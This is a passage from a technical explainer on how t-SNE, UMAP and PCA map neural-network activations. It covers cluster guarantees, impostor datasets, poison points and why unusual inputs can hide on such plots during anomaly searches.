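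v(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. Because UMAP subtracts this distance, the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of e⁰ = 1, however far away it is. UMAP then adjusts σᵢ until the k weights add up to log₂ k, which plays much the same role as perplexity in t-SNE.

In the example, k is 3 and the plain distances from A are 1, 1.41 and 2.24. After the subtraction they are 0, 0.41 and 1.24. The weights must add up to log₂ 3, or 1.58, so σ is 0.56, which gives weights of 1 for B, 0.48 for C and 0.11 for D. Any point outside the k nearest gets a weight of exactly 0.

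A link may have different weights in its two directions, here a and b, and UMAP combines them as

v = a + b − ab

If each weight were the probability that a link exists, v would be the probability that at least one of the two links exists. For example, if A gives C a weight of 0.48 and C gives A a weight of 0.30, v is 0.64. If either weight is 1, v is also 1, so every point keeps at least one full-strength link. Even an extreme outlier therefore gets a neighbour, as it does in t-SNE.

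The subtraction and the adjustable σ follow from an assumption that the data are spread evenly over some curved surface, the "uniform manifold" in UMAP's name. Real activations rarely are, so UMAP in effect uses a different distance scale around each point, stretching distances in crowded regions and shrinking them in sparse ones until the points look evenly spaced.

### How UMAP draws the graph

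On the page, UMAP measures the similarity of two points with a curve close to the one in t-SNE:

w = 1 / (1 + a d²ᵇ)

The constants a and b in this curve depend on a setting called the minimum distance. UMAP sets them so that w stays near 1 up to that distance and then decays. Böhm and colleagues give a ≈ 1.6 and b ≈ 0.9 for the default settings. With these values, two points have a similarity of about 0.69 at a distance of 0.5, and 0.08 at a distance of 3. If both constants are 1, the curve is identical to t-SNE's.

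The stated objective is to minimise the cross-entropy between the weights v in the graph and the similarities w on the page:

Σ [ v log(v / w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v) / (1 − w)) ]

The first part is large when linked points lie far apart, so it pulls them together. The second is large when unlinked points lie close together, so it pushes them apart. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP doesn't divide w by a total over all pairs, so it can update one pair of points without recalculating the rest.

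Most pairs have no link, and computing the repulsion between all of them would take too long, so UMAP uses a shortcut called negative sampling. It goes through the links, picks each with a probability equal to its weight and pulls the two linked points together. After each pull, it chooses a few random points, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from them. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) notes that the random points don't move.

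These shortcuts make UMAP fast. In tests by McInnes and colleagues, UMAP laid out 70,000 handwritten digits in 87 seconds, while two t-SNE programs took 292 and 1,450 seconds. Speed matters for an atlas built from a million activation vectors.

### What the shortcut does to the layout

Negative sampling changes the result as well as the running time. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated what the procedure minimises on average. The attraction has the intended strength, but the repulsion between two unlinked points has a weight of roughly

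r = m log₂(k) / n

instead of 1, where m is the number of random points per pull. In a dataset of 100,000 activation vectors with the default settings, r is about 0.0002. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) gives a similar formula and adds that the objective as originally stated leads to too much repulsion in practice. The shortcut thus accidentally corrects a flaw in the design.

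With so little repulsion, the best similarity for a linked pair becomes v / (v + r). For A and D in the example, v is at least 0.11 and r is 0.0002, so their ideal similarity on the page is at least 0.998, almost the same as for a link of full strength. The positions UMAP aims for therefore depend mainly on which pairs are linked, and little on the weights of the links. Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on gene activity data from roundworm cells. They reversed the weights, so that each point's most distant listed neighbour had the strongest link, and the map was about as good as the original.

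Böhm and colleagues found something similar for t-SNE. When they replaced its Gaussian affinities with equal affinities for each point's 15 nearest neighbours, the layout of the handwritten digits hardly changed. In both algorithms, the lists of nearest neighbours largely determine where the points go. The choice of distance measure therefore matters to an investigator, because it determines which points are on those lists.

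### What the objectives leave out

Both objectives reward keeping neighbours together, and neither contains a term for preserving long distances. In UMAP's graph, a point just outside the k nearest neighbours and one on the far side of activation space both have a weight of 0. In t-SNE, with σ held fixed, moving D from a squared distance of 5 to one of 50 would lower its affinity from 0.01 to practically 0, and moving it further would make almost no difference. Two groups may end up at opposite ends of the page because they are very different, or because other groups took up the space between them.

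Both methods also lose information about density. t-SNE gives every point the same perplexity, and UMAP rescales distances around every point, so a tight group and a loose group can take up similar areas in the plot. Damrich and Hamprecht cite earlier findings that UMAP spreads out dense regions and contracts sparse ones. In their own test, they gave UMAP 1,000 points that already lay on a flat ring of even density and started it from the correct layout, but UMAP still squeezed the ring's width almost to a line.

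The amount of empty space between clusters depends on the balance between attraction and repulsion. When Böhm and colleagues ran ordinary t-SNE on 70,000 handwritten digits, the clusters had little space between them. When they kept the attraction at 4 times its normal strength after the early exaggeration phase, the clusters shrank, the gaps widened and the map looked much like UMAP's. The digits were the same, so a wide gap on a UMAP plot is partly a product of the algorithm. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that readers can't always infer from a t-SNE plot how separate the clusters are or how remote the outliers are in the original data.

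### The settings

Perplexity in t-SNE and the number of neighbours in UMAP control the scale of structure the layout can show. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities, and most software now uses 30. McInnes and colleagues explain that using few neighbours shows fine detail but tends to break the graph into pieces, while using many shows the broad arrangement but averages out the detail. Using too few neighbours can also make random noise appear structured.

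The size of an anomalous group also matters. If only six inputs share an odd feature, each can link to only five others in the group. With k = 15, at least ten of its links must go to inputs outside the group, and these links pull the six towards the rest of the data. An investigator looking for small groups therefore has reason to try a low k first, and then to check whether the groups that appear are real.

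UMAP's minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can pack together in the plot, but it doesn't affect the neighbor graph. McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic. A low value gives dense clumps, and a higher one spreads the points out so that a reader can tell them apart.

Initialisation sets the points' starting positions. The original t-SNE starts at random, though some newer software starts from a PCA layout. UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout, which it calculates from the whole graph and which already places well-connected regions near each other. McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP captures more of the overall arrangement than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman, whose work Damrich and Hamprecht discuss, attribute this advantage to the starting positions and found that t-SNE does about as well from a similar start.

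The random seed fixes the random choices in a run. t-SNE chooses its starting positions at random, and different starting positions can lead to different layouts because gradient descent stops at an arrangement that no small step can improve, even if a better one exists. UMAP also makes random choices when it searches for neighbours and samples repulsions. McInnes and colleagues compared layouts of samples from a million blood-cell measurements with the layout of the full set. UMAP's layouts varied less than t-SNE's, even when UMAP used only 5% of the data. Fixing the seed makes a layout repeatable, but to find out whether a group depends on chance, an investigator has to rerun the algorithm with a different seed.

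### How PCA differs

PCA is linear, so each coordinate of a point is a weighted sum of its activations, with the same weights for every point. It uses no forces, neighbours or random starting positions. The weights show which neurons contribute most to an axis, whereas the axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no meaning of their own. The same data always give the same PCA layout, apart from possible mirror images, and an investigator can add a new input by applying the same weights to its activation vector.

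PCA keeps the directions of largest variance, so it mostly preserves the distances between widely separated points. This makes it better than t-SNE or UMAP for judging how far apart two groups are, provided they differ along the directions it keeps. It is worse at keeping close neighbours together, especially when the data lie on a curved surface that a flat projection cannot flatten without distortion. Van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce their data to 30 dimensions before running t-SNE, which sped up the calculation and removed some noise. But if an anomaly differs from other inputs only along a direction that PCA has discarded, t-SNE cannot recover that difference.

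## Does a cluster on the map mean a cluster in the activations?

A cluster on the map does not necessarily mean a cluster in the activations. If clusters in activation space are far enough apart, t-SNE shows them as separate clumps, and mathematicians have proved this under certain conditions. But t-SNE can draw equally clear clumps from points that are all almost the same distance apart, and it can break up or blur groups that really exist. UMAP shares most of these problems.

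### What the proofs guarantee

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) each proved that t-SNE displays clusters when the data meet certain conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, restate the conditions and check how often real data meet them.

Linderman and Steinerberger require any two points in the same cluster to have a shared affinity of at least

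1 / (10 × N × cluster size)

where N is the number of points in the dataset. This is about a tenth of the affinity they would have if every point divided its affinity equally among the members of its cluster. If the data meet this condition and t-SNE starts from a tiny cloud with suitable settings, each cluster shrinks exponentially on the page until it is smaller than a fixed size.

Arora and colleagues instead set conditions on distances under which t-SNE separates clusters with high probability. Each cluster must be roughly spherical, with a typical squared distance b between its members. Points in different clusters must be separated by a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log N) times the larger of the two clusters' b values, where N is the number of points and γ is a constant that also limits how close together two members of a cluster may be. With γ = 1 and 10,000 points, the factor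 is 10.2, so points in different clusters must be about 3.2 times as far apart as typical members of the same cluster.

The guarantee also requires every cluster to have at least a tenth as many points as the average cluster. In a map of 100,000 activation vectors that form ten clusters, this means at least 1,000 vectors per cluster. The guarantee would not cover a group of 50 photographs with the same watermark, however distinct their activations were.

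Real data rarely meet either set of conditions. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues found that 48% of the pairs within clusters had affinities below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum. They also checked seven datasets against Arora and colleagues' separation condition, and none met it for any value of γ they tried. t-SNE can still work on such data, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Van der Maaten and Hinton's original map, for example, separated handwritten digits very well. But an investigator studying real activations usually can't rely on the proofs.

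### Clear clusters from almost equal distances

Even where the guarantees apply, they show only that clusters in the data produce clusters on the map. Bergam and colleagues proved that clusters on the map do not imply clusters in the data, because adding the same constant to all the squared distances between data points doesn't change t-SNE's output.

The four-point example from the explanation of t-SNE shows why. B, C and D lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 5 from A, and their affinities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101, 102 and 105. With 2σ² = 1, this multiplies each exponential in the affinity formula by e⁻¹⁰⁰. That factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the affinities stay the same. The same cancellation happens for every σ, so the perplexity search also selects the same σ. t-SNE therefore starts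 from the same affinities and has the same possible layouts. But D is now only 1.02 times as far from A as B is, down from 2.24 times.

Points with these new distances exist, given enough dimensions. We can construct them by giving each point its own extra dimension and moving it √50 along that dimension. Any two points then differ by √50 in each of two new dimensions, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

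Bergam and colleagues' Theorem 3 generalizes this in terms of silhouette scores. For any dataset divided into clusters and any fraction, however small, there is another dataset whose average silhouette score is that fraction of the original's, and t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible final layouts for both, at every perplexity. For example, if the original scores 0.6, a dataset that scores 0.006 can produce the same plot. As a corollary, a plot on which the clusters have a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

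Their Theorem 5 shows that for any two layouts t-SNE could produce from a given number of points, such as one with two tight clumps and one with ten, there are two almost identical datasets that can produce them. The datasets' corresponding squared distances can differ by less than 1%, or by less than any other tolerance. The proof adds a large constant to the squared distances of both datasets and rescales the results, so that all distances are nearly equal. If the distances were exactly equal, the points would form a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron.

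Bergam and colleagues also demonstrated both effects in practice. They took PBMC3k, a standard dataset of gene activity in 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers per cell, and built an impostor dataset whose points were all almost equally far apart. The two t-SNE plots were essentially indistinguishable, although a chart of the distances showed much weaker clusters in the impostor. They also took a regular simplex of 200 points, which has no clusters because every point is the same distance from every other. They produced very different t-SNE plots from it by changing the squared distances by no more than 1%.

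They ran UMAP on the same datasets. The simplex was just as unstable. The clusters of the impostor looked much like those of the real cells but changed places, so the added constant does have some effect on UMAP. The four-point example helps explain why. UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from the plain distances, not the squared ones. Adding 100 changes the weights of the links from A to B, C and D from 1, 0.48 and 0.11 to 1, 0.51 and 0.07. These changes are too small for anyone to tell from them that the distances have become almost equal.

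### How worrying are the impostors?

Bergam and colleagues built the impostors deliberately, and the construction may need almost as many dimensions as there are points. The blood-cell impostor can occupy up to 2,637 dimensions, whereas the original data had 50. A layer with 512 neurons can contain at most 513 points at exactly equal distances, so the theorems don't prove that 100,000 activation vectors from such a layer could be an impostor. However, many real high-dimensional datasets have nearly equal distances between points, and an investigator can check for this by comparing the largest and smallest distances in a sample.

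Many people reduce the data with PCA first, which removes the exact invariance but doesn't solve the problem. In a test with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar plots from datasets with very different silhouette scores.

An impostor's clusters still reflect some real grouping, but the plot misrepresents how strong it is. Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours, and members of a group remain slightly closer to one another than to outsiders. Ignoring the constant can even help, because independent noise in hundreds of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. A method that ignores this amount can recover groups that the noise would otherwise hide. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit and cite earlier work on it.

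The strength of a group is important when looking for anomalies. A backdoor that sends doctored stop signs to their own region of activation space and a faint tendency for night-time photographs to have similar activations could both appear as a compact island on the map. Rerunning t-SNE with another seed or perplexity would not distinguish the two cases, because Theorem 3 holds for every perplexity and every possible final layout. A group that appears in all of twenty reruns may still be very weakly separated in activation space, and only the original distances can show whether it is.

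A map can also show entirely spurious clusters. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, an interactive essay by Martin Wattenberg and colleagues (2016), uses simple artificial examples to prevent common misreadings. In *t-viSNE*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) list the pitfalls the essay demonstrated, including that random input can produce clusters. Their software for inspecting t-SNE plots covers most of the other pitfalls, but they left this one for future work.

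### Clusters that disappear

t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist, and in some cases a single extra point is enough. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points in total from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE separated the clouds as expected. They then added one "poison point" at the mean of all 400, and the two clusters on the plot fell apart.

This happens because of the geometry of high dimensions. Suppose each coordinate varies around the centre of its cloud with a variance of 1. Two points from the same cloud are then about √4,000, or 63, apart, because their random deviations add up over 2,000 dimensions. The overall mean has no random deviation of its own, so it is only about √2,000, or 45, from each point, plus a little for the gap between the clouds. This makes it the nearest neighbour of most points in both clouds. Their affinities shift towards it and away from the other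 members of their own cloud, and t-SNE pulls them all towards the same spot.

The effect persisted when Bergam and colleagues increased the dataset to 5,000 points. A single poison point hardly changed a PCA plot, because one point at the centre barely affects the directions of greatest spread. It changed UMAP plots less than t-SNE plots, but several such points could considerably change the shapes of UMAP's clusters.

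Theorem 7 describes an extreme case in which t-SNE cannot distinguish clustered data from unclustered data. One dataset is a regular simplex, in which all points are the same distance apart, so its silhouette score is 0 for any division into clusters. The other has two equal groups. Points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are √3, or 1.73, apart, which gives a score of (1.73 − 1) / 1.73 = 0.42. After one central point is added to each dataset, t-SNE computes exactly the same affinities for both.

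The theorem applies only at a perplexity of 1, where each point gives all its affinity to its nearest neighbour, and nobody would normally use a value that low. The experiments suggest that the damage is similar at ordinary perplexities, but there is no proof of this. The clouds in the experiment were also artificial and filled all 2,000 dimensions, while activations often vary mainly along far fewer directions. An investigator can still create the problem by accident, by adding the average activation vector of a class to the data to see where it lands on the plot.

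Yang and colleagues tested t-SNE on five real datasets without adding anything to them, and it failed to show the main clusters in any of them. The datasets ranged from 58,000 sensor readings from space shuttles to 11 million simulated particle collisions. To check first that t-SNE's input contained the clusters, they arranged the affinities in a table with the members of each cluster next to one another. In all five datasets, the strong affinities formed blocks along the diagonal, which confirmed that the clusters were there. Three of the t-SNE plots looked like a single diamond made up of many small groups, one was nearly a ball, and the last was a tangle.

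Changing t-SNE's settings or its optimisation algorithm did not reveal the clusters. On the three smallest datasets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, changed how slowly the similarity curve on the page decays, and tried two other optimisation algorithms. These algorithms often found layouts with a lower Kullback-Leibler divergence, which are better by t-SNE's own standard, but the clusters remained hidden. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly, even though its layouts had a higher divergence than t-SNE's. The problem in these cases is therefore t-SNE's objective, not a poor search for the optimum.

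None of the five datasets contains neural network activations, and Yang and colleagues selected them as counter-examples, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The diamond-shaped plots are the most relevant to finding anomalies, because when a large class breaks into dozens of small islands, each island looks like an anomaly and a real one would not stand out.

### Size, gaps and position

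If the small group of "speed limit" signs lands next to the stop signs on a t-SNE plot, that isn't enough to conclude that the network treats them much like stop signs, or that somebody may have planted a backdoor. A wide gap on the plot also doesn't necessarily mean a big difference, and a tight clump doesn't necessarily mean that the images are nearly identical.

The area of a clump and the width of a gap depend partly on the algorithm, for the reasons given in the explanation of t-SNE and UMAP. The number of dots in a clump is still correct, because each dot represents one input.

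The relative position of clusters on the map is unreliable because distant clusters hardly affect each other during the optimisation. In t-SNE, the repulsion between two points with almost no affinity in activation space is roughly proportional to w² × d, where d is their distance on the page and w = 1 / (1 + d²). This is 0.25 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 20, some 2,000 times weaker. With so little force to correct their arrangement, clusters that far apart tend to stay where the early steps left them, which depends on their starting positions.

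A random starting layout can split one cluster on the map. If the cluster's members begin on opposite sides of the page with another cluster between them, the two halves may stay apart and look like separate clusters. Modern software reduces this risk by starting from an informative layout. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 researchers in the field, cites Kobak and Linderman (2021) for this practice. An informative start also makes the map easier to reproduce, but a reproducible map can still be distorted.

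Biologists routinely use these plots to look for cell types and have learned similar lessons. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for researchers who study the brain's glial cells, warns that each run of UMAP may give a slightly different plot and that the distances between cell types in the plot are meaningless.

de Bodt and colleagues compare six methods on four datasets, and their examples show how much the number and arrangement of the clusters depend on the method. One dataset consists of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. Both t-SNE and UMAP grouped the paragraphs by topic. UMAP showed larger, more clearly separated topics, while t-SNE emphasised smaller ones, such as individual countries within the topic of world countries. Neither division is wrong, but an investigator who counted the islands would get two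 different answers.

t-SNE and UMAP plots of 23,800 mouse brain cells showed about a dozen separate families of cells. They did not show that these families belong to three broad classes, which were obvious on a PCA plot. Another dataset followed primate brain tissue as it developed in the laboratory over 120 days. Its cells should form a continuous progression. Two methods designed for gradual change showed one, but UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters. A network's activations can also change gradually, for instance with the number of people in a photograph, so two clusters on a plot may be the ends of one continuous range.

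In a dataset of 3,450 human genomes, a person with parents from different continents could appear inside one population's cluster instead of between the two populations' clusters. de Bodt and colleagues conclude that these methods can exaggerate the separation between groups. Similarly, an input that mixes two concepts might land deep inside one concept's cluster, and the plot would not show its connection to the other.

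### How many neighbours fit on a page?

A better algorithm might remove some of these errors, but it can't remove all of them. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) study how many dimensions any method would need to keep neighbours close together and other points apart. Their basic requirement is that, for some distance r, all neighbours are closer than r on the map and all other pairs are at least r apart. The map may distort everything else. A looser version lets the two ranges of distance overlap.

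The difficulty is easiest to see with a star, in which one central point is a neighbour of all the others but no two of the others are neighbours. On a flat page, at most five points can lie within a distance r of the centre and still be more than r apart. With a sixth, two of them would form an angle of 60 degrees or less at the centre, which would put them within r of each other. The poison point is much like the centre of a star, since it is close to hundreds of points that are not especially close to one another.

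Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions required grows with the logarithm of the number of points. It grows almost as fast if every point has the same small number of neighbours. For ordinary Euclidean space and the basic requirement, they prove a far higher minimum of n/15 − 1/4 dimensions for n points, or about 666 dimensions for 10,000 points.

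They conclude that two- and three-dimensional plots must misrepresent some of the neighbourhood structure. The warning is sound, but the theorems are less decisive for a typical map of activations than they may appear. The minimum of 666 dimensions applies to patterns of neighbours drawn at random from all possible patterns, and in most of these each point neighbours about half the others. With a more realistic 16 neighbours per point, the formula gives a minimum of about 2 for 100,000 points. A flat page counts as 3 on the formula's measure of dimension, so the theorem does not rule out a faithful flat map of that many points.

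The result is also consistent with the guarantees of Arora and colleagues. As Snoeck and colleagues point out, those guarantees concern the overall clusters, while their own result concerns the neighbours of individual points. A map can therefore separate dogs from cars correctly and still misplace many of the dogs relative to one another. An investigator looking for a subgroup within a class depends on those relative positions.

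### Should anyone use these plots?

The fiercest argument about t-SNE and UMAP plots took place in biology. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that the two methods are unreliable even for exploring data, and compared the plots to art. According to Bergam and colleagues, the paper presented systematic evidence from single-cell data that the plots are highly distorted and often misrepresent both neighbourhoods and clusters. Some critics want scientists to stop using the plots entirely. Lause and colleagues (2024) replied that they are useful in practice.

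de Bodt and colleagues side with the defenders, on certain conditions. Their authors include McInnes, one of UMAP's inventors, and others who have developed methods of this kind, so they are hardly neutral. But they provide measurements as well as opinions. They calculated the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that remained among its ten nearest on the plot, and t-SNE did best of the six methods on their datasets. They also measured how well distances on the plot correlated with the original distances, and here PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve all distances, came out ahead. Critics who judge t-SNE by its distances are testing it on something it was never designed to preserve. Readers do look at those distances, though.

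Defenders also argue that the plots expose things nobody thought to look for. de Bodt and colleagues mention clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, along with wrong labels and duplicated samples. They also note that critics are more lenient towards clustering algorithms, even though these too require subjective choices and force every dataset into separate groups.

Both sides accept that the plots distort the data. They disagree mainly about whether people can look at a striking plot without reading too much into it, and the evidence about users favours the critics. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers to establish how common misuse is, and report that practitioners frequently use the plots to study relationships between clusters, although the distances between clusters are often wrong. *A Critical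 Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use flat projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore, in ways that may lead to false conclusions. de Bodt and colleagues themselves cite studies in which people treated the methods as black boxes and preferred plots with well-separated classes. If people choose between plots this way, they will tend to pick the one that exaggerates the clusters most.

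Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, takes a position between the two camps. He calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration but warns that it easily confuses people who don't understand how it works. Damrich and Hamprecht, whose analysis explains much of UMAP's behaviour, likewise say that it isn't guaranteed to be faithful and that nobody should take its plots at face value.

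The defenders' conditions seem workable for finding anomalies. De Bodt and colleagues advise trying several methods, testing every hypothesis independently of the plot, and never running further calculations on two-dimensional coordinates. The last rule forbids the common shortcut of running a clustering algorithm on the plotted points and reporting its groups as groups in the data. An investigator who has the activation vectors can cluster them directly and use the plot only to decide where to look.

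de Bodt and colleagues also say that outliers become immediately apparent on such plots. That claim is harder to defend, because Bergam and colleagues have proved that t-SNE cannot draw any point extremely far from the rest.

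## Does an unusual input show up as an outlier on the map?

An unusual input often doesn't show up as an outlier on the map. An input whose activation vector lies far from all the others can land at the edge of an ordinary cluster on a t-SNE or UMAP plot, or even in the middle of one. Conversely, a small, isolated group of points on the plot may just be several copies of one photograph.

### How neighbours pull in a remote point

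In t-SNE, each point's affinities for the others must add up to 1, however far away the others are. In the four-point example, B, C and D lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 5 from A. Suppose A alone moves about 100 units along a new dimension, so its squared distances from them become 10,000, 10,001 and 10,004. A is now an extreme outlier, because B, C and D are still within four units of one another. But its affinities for them are still 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, because affinities depend only on the differences between the squared distances, which haven't changed.

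Moving A to a hundred times its previous distance from B reduces B's affinity for A to almost nothing, but it reduces their shared affinity by only about an eighth. If B's affinity for A was 0.10 before the move, the shared affinity drops from (0.72 + 0.10) / 8, or about 0.10, to 0.72 / 8 = 0.09.

The same holds in larger datasets, because t-SNE gives every point a total shared affinity of at least 1/(2n), which is half the average of 1/n. On the map, however, t-SNE uses the same curve to convert distance to affinity for every point, so a point can only have that much affinity if it lies reasonably close to some of the others.

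UMAP has a similar effect because it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. After A moves away, its links to B, C and D have almost the same weights as before. By default, UMAP links an outlier in a real dataset to 15 neighbours, which are probably all in the main body of the data. Even the weak links pull it in, because UMAP's layouts depend little on the weights.

### A limit on how far out a point can lie

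The impostor dataset paper also proves a limit on how isolated a point can look in t-SNE. It measures isolation with an outlier number, α, based on the widest empty gap between two parallel flat boundaries that have the suspected outlier on one side and all the other points on the other. α is the width of this gap divided by the largest distance between any two of the other points, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. For example, a point separated by a gap of 50 from a group 10 units across has an α of 5. A point inside the region that the others enclose has an α of 0.

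Their Theorem 9 concerns stationary layouts, in which the forces on every point balance and gradient descent can stop. In any such layout, α is at most 3.266 plus a term that shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows. For 100 points, the limit is about 3.3. This limit applies to every dataset and perplexity, so an input with an α of 1,000 in activation space can't have an α much above 3.27 on the map. The accompanying text gives a limit of roughly 3.6, but the proof supports the lower figure.

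The proof compares the remote point's total affinity in the data with its total affinity in the plot. Suppose a plot has 1,000 points, of which 999 lie within 20 units of one another and the last is at least 100 units from all of them. The similarity weight between the remote point and any other point is at most 1 / (1 + 100²), or about 0.0001, while the weight between any two of the other points is at least 1 / (1 + 20²), or about 0.0025. t-SNE divides each weight by the sum over all pairs, so the remote point's total affinity in the plot is at most 0.00004. Its total affinity in the data is at least 1/2,000 = 0.0005, more than 12 times as much.

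The attraction on the remote point therefore outweighs the repulsion. All the other points lie on the same side of it, so it has to move towards them. The full proof also covers the case where the other points are at different distances from it.

Even with a limit of 3.27, an outlier could be the most conspicuous thing on the plot, because its dot could sit three diameters away from everything else. The theorem shows that readers can't judge how extreme an outlier is, but it doesn't settle whether t-SNE would hide the outlier altogether. In the researchers' experiments, though, t-SNE seldom drew an outlier with an α above 0.2.

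### Hidden frauds and invisible additions

One experiment used 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 numbers per record. t-SNE mixed the frauds with the legitimate records, while PCA kept most of them apart. Every fraud had an α above 0 when compared with the legitimate records, but almost every ordinary point in a 30-dimensional bell-shaped cloud would have one too. If the variance is 1 in each dimension, a typical point lies about √30, or 5.5, from the centre, and hardly any of 5,000 other points would reach even 4 in that direction. The frauds may therefore not have been very extreme. PCA still showed a difference that t-SNE hid, although this was only one sample from one dataset.

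The researchers also tested artificial data with known extreme outliers, placing 1, 10 or 100 points more than a diameter away from a pair of clusters. In the t-SNE map, the outliers were fitted into the arrangement of the clusters. PCA showed the outliers widely scattered, but they dominated the layout and obscured the clusters.

In a test on text, the researchers used the language model RoBERTa to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They used the silhouette score of the articles' positions on the plot to measure how well t-SNE separated the topics. Adding 1,100 remote points, with α between 0.8 and 1, did not reduce the score. These points made up a third of the dots on the plot but did not separate clearly from the articles.

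Adding 220 central points could halve the score. Each point was the average of ten random articles, combined with the centre of one of two large clusters. Like the single poison point in the two-cloud experiment, these points drew affinity away from the links within each topic. An investigator can't assume that the inputs that disturb a t-SNE plot most are the most unusual ones, since these central mixtures did far more damage than extreme points.

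UMAP also hid remote points in the researchers' tests. t-SNE often left them at the edge of a cluster, whereas UMAP was more likely to put them deep inside one, where they are harder to notice.

### Linking points only by mutual consent

Schubert and Gertz (2017), in *Intrinsic t-Stochastic Neighbor Embedding for Visualization and Outlier Detection*, noticed that t-SNE pulls outliers too close to their neighbours. They attributed this to averaging the two affinities between each pair of points, which links the points strongly even if only one has the other as a near neighbour. They instead multiply the two affinities and take the square root, which gives a strong link only when both are large.

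For A and B in the example, the average of 0.72 and 0.10 is 0.41, and it falls only to 0.36 when A moves away. The square root of the product falls from 0.27 to almost 0, so B no longer keeps A close to it on the map.

Schubert and Gertz tried this on images of handwritten digits, using the pixels. Ordinary t-SNE had attached many stray digits to the border of the cluster of 1s, and the new formula separated them from it. The new map also adjusts distances for the number of dimensions along which the data vary locally, but this made little difference on its own. The evidence for the improvement is a visual comparison of plots. Most of the 50 digits that an outlier score ranked as most unusual also lay apart from the main classes. The score is computed without the map, but both use the same adjusted affinities, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

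With this remedy, repulsion is almost the only force on a point that has almost no affinity for any other, so the point drifts outwards until the program stops. The map then shows that the point is unusual, but its distance from the rest still doesn't measure how unusual.

### Specks that are not outliers

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with a hypothetical medical student who uses their software to explore real data on 699 breast cancer cases, each scored from 1 to 10 on nine features. On the t-SNE plot, the student notices one malignant case among benign ones, far from the other malignant cases, and suspects that t-SNE has misplaced it. She selects the dots around it and compares their original scores. The malignant case closely resembles its benign neighbours on most features, so t-SNE put it in the right place, even though its label is unusual for that part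 of the data.

The student then zooms in and finds several small, tight groups. She selects one and checks the original data, where all the cases in the group have identical scores. Such matches are common when each case has only nine whole-number scores. But two different photographs rarely produce the same several hundred activations, so identical vectors from a network usually come from duplicate files or patches of the same blank background.

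If UMAP links each vector to its 15 nearest neighbours, 16 identical vectors can have all their links to one another. Unless an outside vector has one of the copies among its own nearest neighbours, the group becomes a separate fragment of the neighbour graph, and no links attract it to the rest of the data. Its position then depends on where it started and on random repulsion. In t-SNE, 40 identical vectors at a perplexity of 30 likewise have practically all their affinity with one another. The map may therefore isolate 16 copies of an ordinary photograph, while an input that is remote in the original space may be placed in a crowded region.

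Removing exact duplicates before making the map prevents the simplest cases. Near-duplicates, such as resized copies of a photograph or successive frames of a video, are harder to catch because their vectors differ slightly. They also form real clusters in activation space, but these clusters result from how the data was collected, not from anything odd about the network.

A group that looks tight on the plot may even be sparse in the original data. In a second case study, with data on 768 women tested for diabetes, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found such a group, which looked almost like a single dot. It spread out when they chose a layout with a perplexity of 10 instead of 50. Their software can colour each dot by the width of the bell curve that t-SNE used for it, which recovers some of the lost information about density.

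That colouring would miss A in the four-point example because t-SNE uses the same width whether A is at a distance of 100 or 1. Colouring the dots by the distance to their nearest neighbour in activation space would reveal A. UMAP already calculates this distance before subtracting it.

### Why PCA is only a partial answer

PCA projects activation vectors onto a plane, which can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them. So if a dot lies far from all the others on a PCA plot, its activation vector is at least that far from theirs, as long as the axes haven't been rescaled. t-SNE and UMAP do not guarantee this.

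An outlier can fail to stand out on a PCA plot, because the plot shows only the two directions of greatest variance. One remote point adds little variance to a large dataset. If it lies at a distance L from n other points, along a direction in which the others don't vary, it creates a variance of about L²/n in that direction. The plot will show that direction only if this variance exceeds the variance along the second principal direction, so L must be greater than √n times the second direction's standard deviation. With 10,000 activation vectors, the outlier must be more than 100 of those standard deviations away. If it is closer, PCA will probably drop its direction and may plot it in the middle of the other points.

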